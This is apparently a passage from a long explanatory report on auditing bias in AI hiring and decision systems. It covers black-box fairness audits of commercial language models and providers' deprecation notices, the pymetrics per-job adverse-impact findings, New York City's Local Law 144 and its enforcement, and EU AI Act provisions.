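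This evidence comes from one invented task and one author, who coded the providers' documents alone with the help of a language model. It supports the modest claim that an audit from 2025 would still have been right a year later about whom the models favoured, but often wrong about how much. That error matters wherever a rule depends on a number, and New York City's bias-audit law for hiring software lets an employer rely on one audit for up to a year.

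### The notice that providers promise

| Company | Promised notice | Notice for the models in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Google | None stated for stable models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still in service |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks for a removal, 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1: no date of notice found |

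Facchini concludes that the providers broke their own policies in both cases where a comparison was possible. This looks right for GPT-4.1. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut the model down on 14 January 2027. It reserves the right to shut models down sooner for safety or compliance reasons, but has not cited any such reason here. The Mistral case is less certain, because Facchini read the policy in October 2026, eight months after Mistral gave notice, and Mistral may have added the promise in between.

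Two cases are also too few to show that providers usually break such promises. The OpenAI page that lists GPT-4.1 also gives exactly six months' notice for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1. The retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* all allow the promised 60 days' notice, though often with only a day or two to spare.

The larger problem is that providers' promises of notice, even when kept, cover only withdrawals. Together AI redirects customers to an "upgraded" model after three days, and its definition of an upgrade includes safety tuning, which can alter a bias. Facchini found no promise of notice for changes in how a provider serves the same model. OpenAI says in its documentation only that its set-up changes a few times a year and that this can affect answers.

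### What an auditor can learn from outside

An auditor of a rented model has black-box access, which is enough to check some fairness standards. Demographic parity compares how often each group gets a positive answer, and *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that the auditor can estimate it from questions and answers alone. A standard that involves errors also requires the correct answers, which the auditor cannot get from the model.

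Cost is the other limit, especially if the auditor has to repeat the work after every update. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, reduce it by choosing the questions carefully. They measure how well a model ranks examples, such as hateful comments above harmless ones, and compare this between groups. Their method works in rounds:

1. The auditor sends the model a small, balanced set of texts and records its scores.
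2. The auditor trains two small stand-in models. Both roughly reproduce all the scores so far, but one makes the gap between groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The real gap should lie between the two.
3. The auditor sends the rented model the texts on which the stand-ins disagree most, then trains them again, until the range is narrow enough.

On a set of online comments, the method needed 144 queries to get the average error down to 0.02, while ordinary balanced sampling needed 5,956. The researchers had deliberately built a large gap of 0.14 into the model in that test. The saving was smaller on biographies scored by GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, where the true gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045 and the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. An auditor who accepted an error of 0.05 on the biographies would need just 148 queries but could not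 tell whether there was a gap. The method also assumes the auditor already has a large stock of texts with known correct labels and groups, and collecting those may cost more than the queries.

Auditors cannot tell why a model changed just by questioning it. Facchini could not tell from the answers whether OpenAI had served GPT-4.1 differently or had quietly replaced it. Black-box auditors also have to trust that the model answers them as it answers everyone else. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) consider an owner who alters answers to hide a bias once the auditor gets close to finding it. Their method compares members of different groups directly, and it can handle this tampering only if the chance of a falsified comparison stays below one half. They also describe a conflict of interest, because questions that reveal more about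 a model also make it easier to copy, which gives owners a reason to restrict auditors' access.

### Why the deployer cannot retrain the model

If the audit finds a bias, the organisation using the model cannot retrain it without the weights and training data, which it does not have. It can only make shallower corrections, such as new instructions or a different threshold.

Some providers have sold fine-tuning as a service, but customers depend on the provider for this too. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from the remaining ones on 6 January 2027. Models already fine-tuned will shut down when their base model does. A company that has trained a bias out of GPT-4.1 will lose that correction on 14 January and, unless OpenAI makes an exception, won't be able to repeat it on the replacement.

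Providers can also withdraw settings that an audit relies on. Facchini fixed the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, wherever the provider allowed it. Google deprecated that setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the latest version of its interface in October.

### Four remedies

The simplest proposal is to record the exact model version with every answer. With such a record, an organisation would have seen at once that Gemini 3.7 Flash had become 3.8. The record would not have explained Claude's rise from 0.71 to 0.88, because the answers carried the same model name in both runs. It would also need a code that changes whenever the provider alters its filters or default settings. Customers can already store whatever version information they get, which Facchini failed to do in 2025.

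Facchini also wants a change of model to trigger a new audit, instead of a fixed date. This is sensible for redirects and retirements, provided the notice is long enough for an audit, which three days hardly is. It fails for unannounced changes. Small regular checks could fill the gap, in line with the continuous monitoring that Vadlamani and colleagues recommend, but they catch only large shifts. If each check sends $n$ requests, half of them about elite founders, the smallest change in effect size that it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is roughly

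$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}}.$$

The figure is 0.30 with 700 requests and 0.11 with Facchini's 5,400. A cheap monthly check would therefore have had a good chance of detecting the change in DeepSeek's successor, but not the one in GPT-4.1.

Using a fixed version of a model prevents the most obvious surprises. Under Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy*, stable models are not silently updated, but general names such as "latest" switch to newer models automatically. But a fixed version lasts only until the provider retires it, and GPT-4.1's results changed even under a dated version name. A customer who stays with an old version also misses the provider's later corrections of its biases.

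An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines avoids most of these problems. It decides when the model changes, can retrain it, and can repeat an old audit years later. DeepSeek-V3.1 can still be used this way, although it is no longer on Together AI's shared service. An organisation that doesn't want to buy hardware can rent machines from Together AI that are reserved for a single customer and can still run many older models. But it has to pay for the capacity and find staff who can correct the model, and a stable model is not necessarily fairer. In the tests of caste bias, the open models mostly did worse than the closed ones, and the largest elite premium in euros in Facchini's second round came from DeepSeek's open model.

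## The hiring-test company pymetrics: fair on average, unequal job by job

The American company pymetrics, which sold hiring tests to large employers, promised its customers much more about bias than language model providers do. It built models for particular jobs, said it tested each one for racial and gender bias before release, and let outside researchers examine its code and later its records. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used those records and found that the company's recommendations looked acceptable under the usual American standard across all jobs combined, but failed it in many individual jobs.

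### From online games to a recommendation

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games based on psychology experiments. The games had no winners or losers and measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. The software turned each person's play into a set of numbers, which a model used to score the person for a job.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how pymetrics built a model using three groups of players. The first was typically 50 to 100 of the client's best current employees in the job. The second was a sample from the pymetrics database, meant to resemble the likely applicants. The model learned to tell these two groups apart, so it was trained to identify resemblance to successful staff, not to predict later performance in the job. The third group, kept for bias testing, usually had over 10,000 past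 players who had stated their race and sex, with equal proportions from each demographic group.

The model did not use race or sex as inputs. The company also checked the measurements from each game for group differences, according to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), and published its testing tool, audit-AI, as open-source software. To build a model, the company's data scientists searched for a combination of game measurements that predicted well and produced small differences between groups. They then ran the model on the test group. To pass, it had to recommend the least successful group at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful one. If no model was both accurate and fair enough, pymetrics could ask the client to reconsider which employees to use as examples, or abandon the model.

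The company also promised to check models after release. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said this was necessary because the mix of real applicants can strongly affect the results.

### The four-fifths rule and the test for chance

The 80 per cent standard, or four-fifths rule, comes from American federal guidelines of 1978. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls it the dominant US legal test for adverse impact, which occurs when a hiring procedure selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another. An auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the regulation, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller differences can also count if they are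 significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

A low ratio is a reason to investigate an employer, but does not by itself prove that the employer broke the law. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) explains that the employer can defend the test by showing that it is valid for the job. The employer can still lose if the other side identifies an alternative that would have had less adverse impact at little extra cost.

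A ratio can also be low by chance, so auditors usually add a test of statistical significance. If two groups have $n_1$ and $n_2$ applicants and selection rates $s_1$ and $s_2$, and $\hat p$ is the selection rate for both groups combined, then

$$z = \frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}.$$

By convention, a $z$ of at least 1.96 is significant. If the two groups had the same chance of selection, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in 20.

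The invented example below has two jobs, with equal numbers of White and Black applicants for each.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Job 2 | 100 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 0.60 | 4.08 |
| Both jobs pooled | 600 of 1,200 | 560 of 1,200 | 0.93 | 1.63 |
| Job 2 with fewer applicants | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.60 | 1.29 |

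Job 2 clearly fails the rule. Pooling the jobs raises the ratio to 0.93 and makes the gap statistically insignificant, because the larger, equal job dilutes the smaller, unequal one. But looking at each job separately means smaller samples, which make it harder to tell a real gap from chance. If job 2 had only 20 applicants in each group, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the gap would not be statistically significant. At these selection rates, it becomes significant only with 47 or more applicants in each group.

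When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the regulation allows evidence from a longer period, or from the same procedure "when used in the same manner in similar circumstances elsewhere". That would justify combining data from several jobs that used one model in the same way. It is a much weaker justification for combining data from everything a provider sells, since pymetrics used hundreds of different models.

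### Two reassuring audits

The company's own researchers examined about 400,000 candidates for 60 jobs and reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 for Black compared with White candidates. Bommasani and colleagues object that this work reported only aggregate results. But even those results included a standard deviation of 0.10 across the models, which means that if the ratios roughly followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have been below 0.8.

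Pymetrics paid for the outside audit, which took place in the summer of 2020. Wilson and other computer scientists at Northeastern University examined the code and documentation for seven completed client models, along with the data for one of them. They manipulated the employee data, as a dishonest client might, but could not produce a biased model that the checks missed. They also found that the software did not stop data scientists from releasing an untested model, but the company required staff to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions and have a colleague review the work, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. They concluded that pymetrics had passed.

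Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) criticised the audit in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*. They pointed out that pymetrics had funded the audit and agreed its scope in advance, and that four of the published paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The company then advertised its product as "independently audited". Young and colleagues doubted that the paper would have appeared if the results had been unfavourable. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) later presented the audit as a favourable example of a company answering for its system.

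The auditors had taken precautions. The money was paid to the university as a research grant, in full, before they delivered their findings. They did not tell pymetrics which tests they would run, and the contract let them publish negative results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson has published the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report, which the audit team wrote without the company.

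These precautions make it unlikely that pymetrics bought the result, and the critics found no error in the tests. The audit's limited scope was a more serious weakness. The auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex, and they did not audit the company's checks on models already in use. They could therefore show that pymetrics ran its pre-release test as described, but not that a model which passed would treat real applicants equally. They raised this doubt themselves, because the test group contained only past applicants to the company's clients who had answered an optional survey.

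### What the real applications showed

Bommasani's team studied what happened after release, using records pymetrics gave them of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. They said a job had adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, and they tested only jobs where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

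| Group | Recommended, all jobs pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Jobs tested | Jobs with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |

The correction is necessary because anyone who runs hundreds of tests will find some significant gaps by chance. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which starts from each test's $p$-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups really had equal chances. It ranks the $m$ tests from the smallest $p$-value to the largest, then finds the last one, at rank $k$, for which

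$$p_k \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05.$$

That result and all those ranked above it count as significant. This aims to keep false alarms to an average of no more than 5 per cent of the significant results. For Black applicants, 82 of the 136 jobs remained significant after this correction. The researchers note that the uncorrected figure still matters in practice, because a regulator may investigate a single employer without testing hundreds of others.

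The 82 jobs attracted a disproportionate number of applicants. They received 39,986 applications from Black people, or 25.9 per cent of all such applications in the analysis, and 30.7 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI's summary for general readers, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, wrongly gives the share of applications as the share of Black applicants affected, rounded to 26 per cent. If the models had recommended Black applicants to these jobs at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The equivalent shortfall for Asian applicants was 29,320, because many more of them applied.

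The jobs that failed were large partly because the method detects gaps more easily in large jobs. As in the example, the same gap may not be significant in a small job, so some of the jobs that passed may have been just as unequal.

Averaging by occupation hid the problem almost as much as averaging across all jobs. The average ratio for Black applicants was above 0.8 in every occupational category except architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 across only eight jobs. But in computing and mathematics, where the average was 0.81, 15 of 48 jobs showed adverse impact before correction and about eight did afterward.

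Some of the largest effects were on combinations of race and sex, which the 2020 audit had left out. Black women sent 43.8 per cent of their applications to jobs with adverse impact on Black women. Only 17 jobs showed adverse impact on women as a whole, and one on men.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that bias should be measured separately for each job because the federal guidelines were written to identify discrimination by a single employer. They imagine a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Its overall selection rates for men and women could be identical, but people apply for specific jobs, and the system would never recommend a woman as a doctor or a man as a nurse.

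### How a model could pass its test and fail in use

If pymetrics followed its own procedure, all of these models passed the four-fifths test before release. The study shows that some later failed it with real applicants, but it does not show why, so the explanations below are conjecture.

The most plausible explanation is that the applicants for a particular job differed from the company's test group. Suppose a model recommends 60 per cent of people recruited at universities and 40 per cent of those who answer an advertisement, whatever their race, because the two kinds of applicant tend to play the games differently. If half the members of each race in the test group came by each route, the model would recommend 50 per cent of each race. But if an employer found 80 per cent of its White applicants at universities and only 20 per cent of its Black ones, the model would recommend 56 per cent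 of the White applicants and 44 per cent of the Black ones. That is a ratio of 0.79, so the model would fail even though it had not changed. Amsterdam's welfare model may have become unbalanced in a similar way when the city used it on new applicants.

The pass mark also left little room for such shifts, because a model with a ratio of 0.81 passed. And pymetrics used the same test group to choose a model and to approve it, which tends to make the chosen model look fairer than it is. This effect was probably small, because the group had more than 10,000 people.

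Clients could cause differences too. In one of the seven completed projects that Wilson and colleagues examined, the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias testing. Employers also chose which staff served as examples, although pymetrics's checks were supposed to catch any problems caused by a bad choice.

The checks after release should have caught many of the remaining failures. pymetrics told the auditors that it withdrew any model that failed on real applicants and trained a replacement on the new data. Bommasani and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so the 82 jobs may include some whose models the company later replaced. For other jobs, pymetrics may not have had enough applicants of known race for a clear result until many people had already applied. The data agreement allowed pymetrics to start fixing problems as soon as it learned of negative findings and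 to have the paper describe those efforts, but the paper mentions none.

### Rejected by every employer

A single provider's models can also lead many employers to reject the same person. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that firms cannot fully observe their competitors' decisions, so an employer would not notice this pattern. The pymetrics records made it possible to follow people across employers.

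Of the people who applied to exactly four positions, 10 per cent (roughly 3,600 people) were rejected for all four. The models rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants on average, so if the four decisions were independent, about 3 per cent of people would fail all four. The researchers made a more careful comparison, using the rejection rates of the particular jobs each person had applied for, and again found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. The study's most prominent figure is that 4 per cent of those who applied to ten positions were rejected for all of them, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so this describes about 21 people.

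Part of the reason is that applicants could play the games only once every 330 days. In between, pymetrics reused their results for each new application, and models that gave similar weight to the same traits scored applicants similarly. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, so an applicant rejected by one would automatically be rejected by the other. But very few people applied to two such employers, so shared models explain little of the overall pattern.

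The researchers argue that this clustering of rejections is distinctive to hiring through a common provider. They compared it with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what would be expected if each company had decided independently.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally attractive to employers, whereas real people differ in ability. A weak candidate might fail at ten employers even if each used a different test. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding about repeated rejection. The records show that rejections clustered, but not how much of the clustering came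 from the shared provider.

A simulation suggests that few people would be rejected by every model. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and obtained results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also ran simulations with jobs drawn from those that people with overlapping applications had applied for. An applicant would need to apply for 25 of these jobs to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. A recommendation also only gets the application to a human recruiter.

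In the actual records, 84 per cent of people applied to just one position that used pymetrics. Repeated rejection by pymetrics was therefore uncommon, but it could be a bigger problem with a provider that screens for most employers in an industry.

### What the records cannot settle

Race was unknown for about 60 per cent of applicants, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about it. The researchers had no names, so they could not estimate race from surnames, as Meta does. They expect that the missing data made them undercount the problem, since they could not test jobs with too few applicants of known race or count affected people who had not stated their race. This is reasonable for the totals, but the impact ratios could be too high or too low if people who report their race play the games differently from those who do not. An internal pymetrics study of four clients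 found consistent reporting across groups, which is some reassurance.

Missing answers also make small samples smaller. The unequal job in the example needed 47 applicants of known race in each group for a significant result. If only 40 per cent of applicants state their race, it would need about 118 applicants in each group.

The study applies the four-fifths rule, an American standard, to applicants around the world. The most common city in the data was London, and only 16 per cent of applicants said they lived in the United States, although more than half gave no country. A job that failed the rule therefore did not necessarily come under American law. The racial categories are American too, so a person in India or Britain may not have found a suitable one.

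The researchers also had no measure of how well anyone performed at work, so they cannot say whether the models chose good employees. They also cannot say whether pymetrics could have built a fairer model that served the employer equally well, a question that could decide a legal case. They could not see whom the employers interviewed or hired. They treat "not recommended" as a rejection because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, far more than recruiters could read.

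Finally, outsiders may be unable to repeat the analysis. The contract allowed pymetrics to remove only confidential information from the paper, so the researchers could publish unfavorable results. But it gave them access to the data only until 31 December 2025, barred them from sharing it without permission, and required them to delete all of it within 24 hours of the agreement ending. They worry that their results will discourage other companies from sharing records voluntarily, and suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access.

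### A newer audit, pooled again

The data end in 2022, the year the hiring-software company Harver bought pymetrics. Harver still sells the test and has it audited under New York City's bias-audit law. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* includes the July 2025 audit by the firm BABL AI, which reviewed Harver's own calculations for 2024 applications. Black applicants now had the highest selection rate, at 59.0 per cent, compared with 57.1 per cent for White applicants. Every reported impact ratio was above 0.9. Race was unknown for 67 per cent of applicants (317,513 of 474,711), an even larger share than in the earlier data.

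The company tells clients that these results show its assessments are fair. BABL AI was more careful, stating that it did not certify the model as "bias-free". The published figures combine all the jobs, and Black applicants can rank first in such figures yet still face adverse impact in every job, as this invented example shows.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate divided by White rate |
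|---|---|---|---|
| Less selective job | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| More selective job | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs pooled | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.13 |

Black applicants do worse in both jobs but better overall, because most of them applied for the job that was easier to get. Nothing in the 2025 audit suggests that this happened at Harver, and its models may well have improved since 2022. Harver could show whether they have by publishing the impact ratio for each job with enough applicants, and the number of jobs with too few to test.

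## New York City's bias-audit law for hiring software

Harver's test was audited in 2025 because of Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021 and has enforced since July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Employers have to measure whether their hiring software treats groups unequally and publish the result, but they don't have to correct any bias they find. Few have published anything, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the others are breaking the law.

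### What an employer has to do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, with its final rules and official guidance, applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or recommend job applicants or employees being considered for promotion. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The job must also be linked to an office in the city. Software that searches for people who haven't applied is exempt.

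The employer is responsible for the audit, although the tool's vendor may arrange one for its customers. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors.

If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If it produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample:

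$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{group's scoring rate}}{\text{scoring rate of the highest-scoring group}}.$$

Comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median can understate the disparity if an employer interviews only the best few applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 540 of the men and 460 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.85, and an audit that did only the required calculation would report that figure. But if the top 100 applicants are 60 men and 40 women, and only they get interviews, the ratio for interviews is 0.67. A gap like this is expected when two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower.

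Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The employer needs a new audit only once a year, even if the vendor changes the model several times in between.

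Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use a tool, with instructions for requesting another selection process. Under the rules, employers need not provide an alternative, so DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) is too generous in describing this as a right to opt out.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but notes that the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by system, applicant or job posting.

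### What the law leaves out

One of the city's worked examples shows that a bad audit result has few consequences. An imaginary employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit" and has the scores audited. The table gives the results for the four largest racial and ethnic groups.

| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 28 | 64% | 1.00 |
| Black | 32 | 50% | 0.78 |
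| Asian | 24 | 42% | 0.65 |
| White | 40 | 38% | 0.58 |

Three of the four ratios fail the four-fifths rule. Under Local Law 144, the employer could post this table and keep using the tool. According to the guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, handles those complaints.

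The example also has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, based on 12 people, three of whom scored above the median. The city has set no standard for statistical significance, so an auditor can publish a figure like this without indicating whether it could be due to chance.

The audits leave out age and disability because the law takes its categories from a federal form on which employers report the race, ethnicity and sex of their staff. Age would be fairly easy to add. An impact ratio for disability would be less meaningful because it would group together people with very different conditions, and many would not disclose theirs.

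An employer can also rely on an audit that combines records from many employers using the same tool, as long as it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The combined records can cover different kinds of jobs. The law therefore permits the same kind of averaging that hid unequal results for individual jobs in the pymetrics records.

Finally, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. If a company gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight in its decisions and two other criteria 30 per cent each, it needs an audit. A competitor that uses the same software but gives the score 30 per cent and an interview 40 per cent does not need one. Applicants cannot find out which weighting an employer uses.

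### A search of 391 employers' websites

In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for audits and notices as a job seeker might. Wright and colleagues confirmed 18 audits and 13 notices across 391 employers, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

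The rest were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no such software, decided that theirs was not covered, or sent their notices by email. Others may have kept an audit private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied when the team wrote to them, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

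The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), said that many, if not most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

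Employers probably hold back bad results, but pooling could produce the same pattern without anyone hiding anything, as it did in the pymetrics records. The published audits don't contain enough to distinguish the two explanations. The sample also consisted largely of employers that recruit Cornell graduates, mostly for professional jobs, and other employers may behave differently.

### How the city checked

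The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff looked at the same audits and found at least 17. The problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

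No tribunal has confirmed the 17 potential violations. Even so, the difference between the two reviews' results is hard to explain except by how carefully each was done. The department had not used its own workbook for such investigations or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews started from companies that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had found to have published an audit, so the comparison left out employers that had published nothing, which are the larger concern.

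For everyone else, the department mostly waited for complaints. The comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general help line, with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. So the small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are obeying the law, especially since rejected applicants seldom know that software screened them.

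The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way of finding violators without them. The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving it no such power.

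The department has since changed more than the law has. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner around the start of 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased its budget and staff. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, names algorithmic decisions as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The department's other priorities include pricing and subscriptions, so it is unclear how much of the new effort will go into hiring audits. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. More staff could catch employers that ignore the bias-audit law or publish poor audits, but the law would not let them make anyone correct a biased tool.

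### Does the law reward employers for not looking?

Wright and colleagues argue that if an employer's lawyers suspect its hiring software would do badly in an audit, they may well advise that publishing nothing is safer. If the audit found a ratio of 0.6, the employer would have to publish evidence that rejected applicants could use against it in court, and no federal authority has offered employers protection from lawsuits over what they publish. An employer that never commissions an audit risks a fine that starts at no more than $500, and only if someone complains, reaches the right office and can show that the tool is covered.

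An audit must normally use records of real applicants, but an employer that has too few may use test data instead, and the city has set no requirements for how to produce it. Employers that do not ask applicants about race and sex can therefore get a less demanding audit than those that do.

One argument for the law is that it has made more information public. Before it, no employer had to reveal how its software treated different groups, and researchers depended on companies such as pymetrics volunteering their records. Enough audits have now been published for *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) to analyse them as a body of evidence. The law has also created paying customers for auditors. Eticas, an auditing firm, built software to automate the required tests, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González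 Sendino, 2025) drew on that work to identify weaknesses in the law's data requirements, choice of groups and metrics. Eticas has an interest in wider audits because it sells them, but the missing age figures and the pooled data are clear from the rules themselves.

The law may also have benefits that a search of websites would miss. An employer that gets a bad result could quietly drop the tool or press the vendor to fix it, and a vendor may test its models more carefully because customers will ask for an audit. There is no good measure of how often this happens. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

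On the evidence so far, the critics are right about the incentives, but that is a reason to change the law more than to abandon it. The city could require every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims an exemption, why. Failing to file would then be a violation that officials could detect without an inspection. A central register of audits would also help, since employers now post them wherever they like on their own sites. Stricter rules do risk pushing employers back to human screening, for which nobody has to publish bias figures. That wouldn't necessarily be fairer, as the case of Amsterdam's caseworkers shows.

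### Legal limits on using sensitive data

To compare groups, auditors must know who belongs to each one, but the law often restricts that information. New York City forbids auditors to infer applicants' race or sex, so the surname method that Meta uses for housing ads would be unlawful in a hiring audit. One sound reason for the ban is that this method can hide a real gap. But applicants whose race is unknown are then left out of the calculation, and in Harver's 2025 audit they were two thirds of all applicants. If auditors could publish an estimate, corrected for known error rates, alongside the recorded figures, readers would learn more than from either alone.

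The European Union's general data protection law tightly restricts the use of information about ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, makes an exception. Under Article 10 of the version adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system may use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The provider must restrict access to the data, must not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

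The 2024 exception removes a legal obstacle but supplies no data. A provider that has never asked applicants about their ethnicity still has to ask, and many applicants will decline to answer. The exception also applies only to providers, although the records that reveal bias often belong to the deployer, as they did in the hospital case. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk group, so anyone planning an audit should check the text as amended in 2026.

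### The European and Colorado laws

The AI Act includes a duty to correct, which New York's law lacks. Its high-risk categories include hiring software and systems that decide on public benefits. Providers of these systems must examine their training data for likely biases and take steps to prevent them. If a system on the market doesn't meet the requirements, the provider must fix, disable or withdraw it. These duties fall on the company that can retrain the model, whereas New York's fall on an employer that usually can't. The Act is weak on verification, because providers of hiring systems generally assess their own compliance, with no outside auditor.

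None of this applies yet. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing their content (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval in June. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only delay the duties. People who want the protections also lose out, because they must wait until the end of 2027 for duties that nobody has tested in practice.

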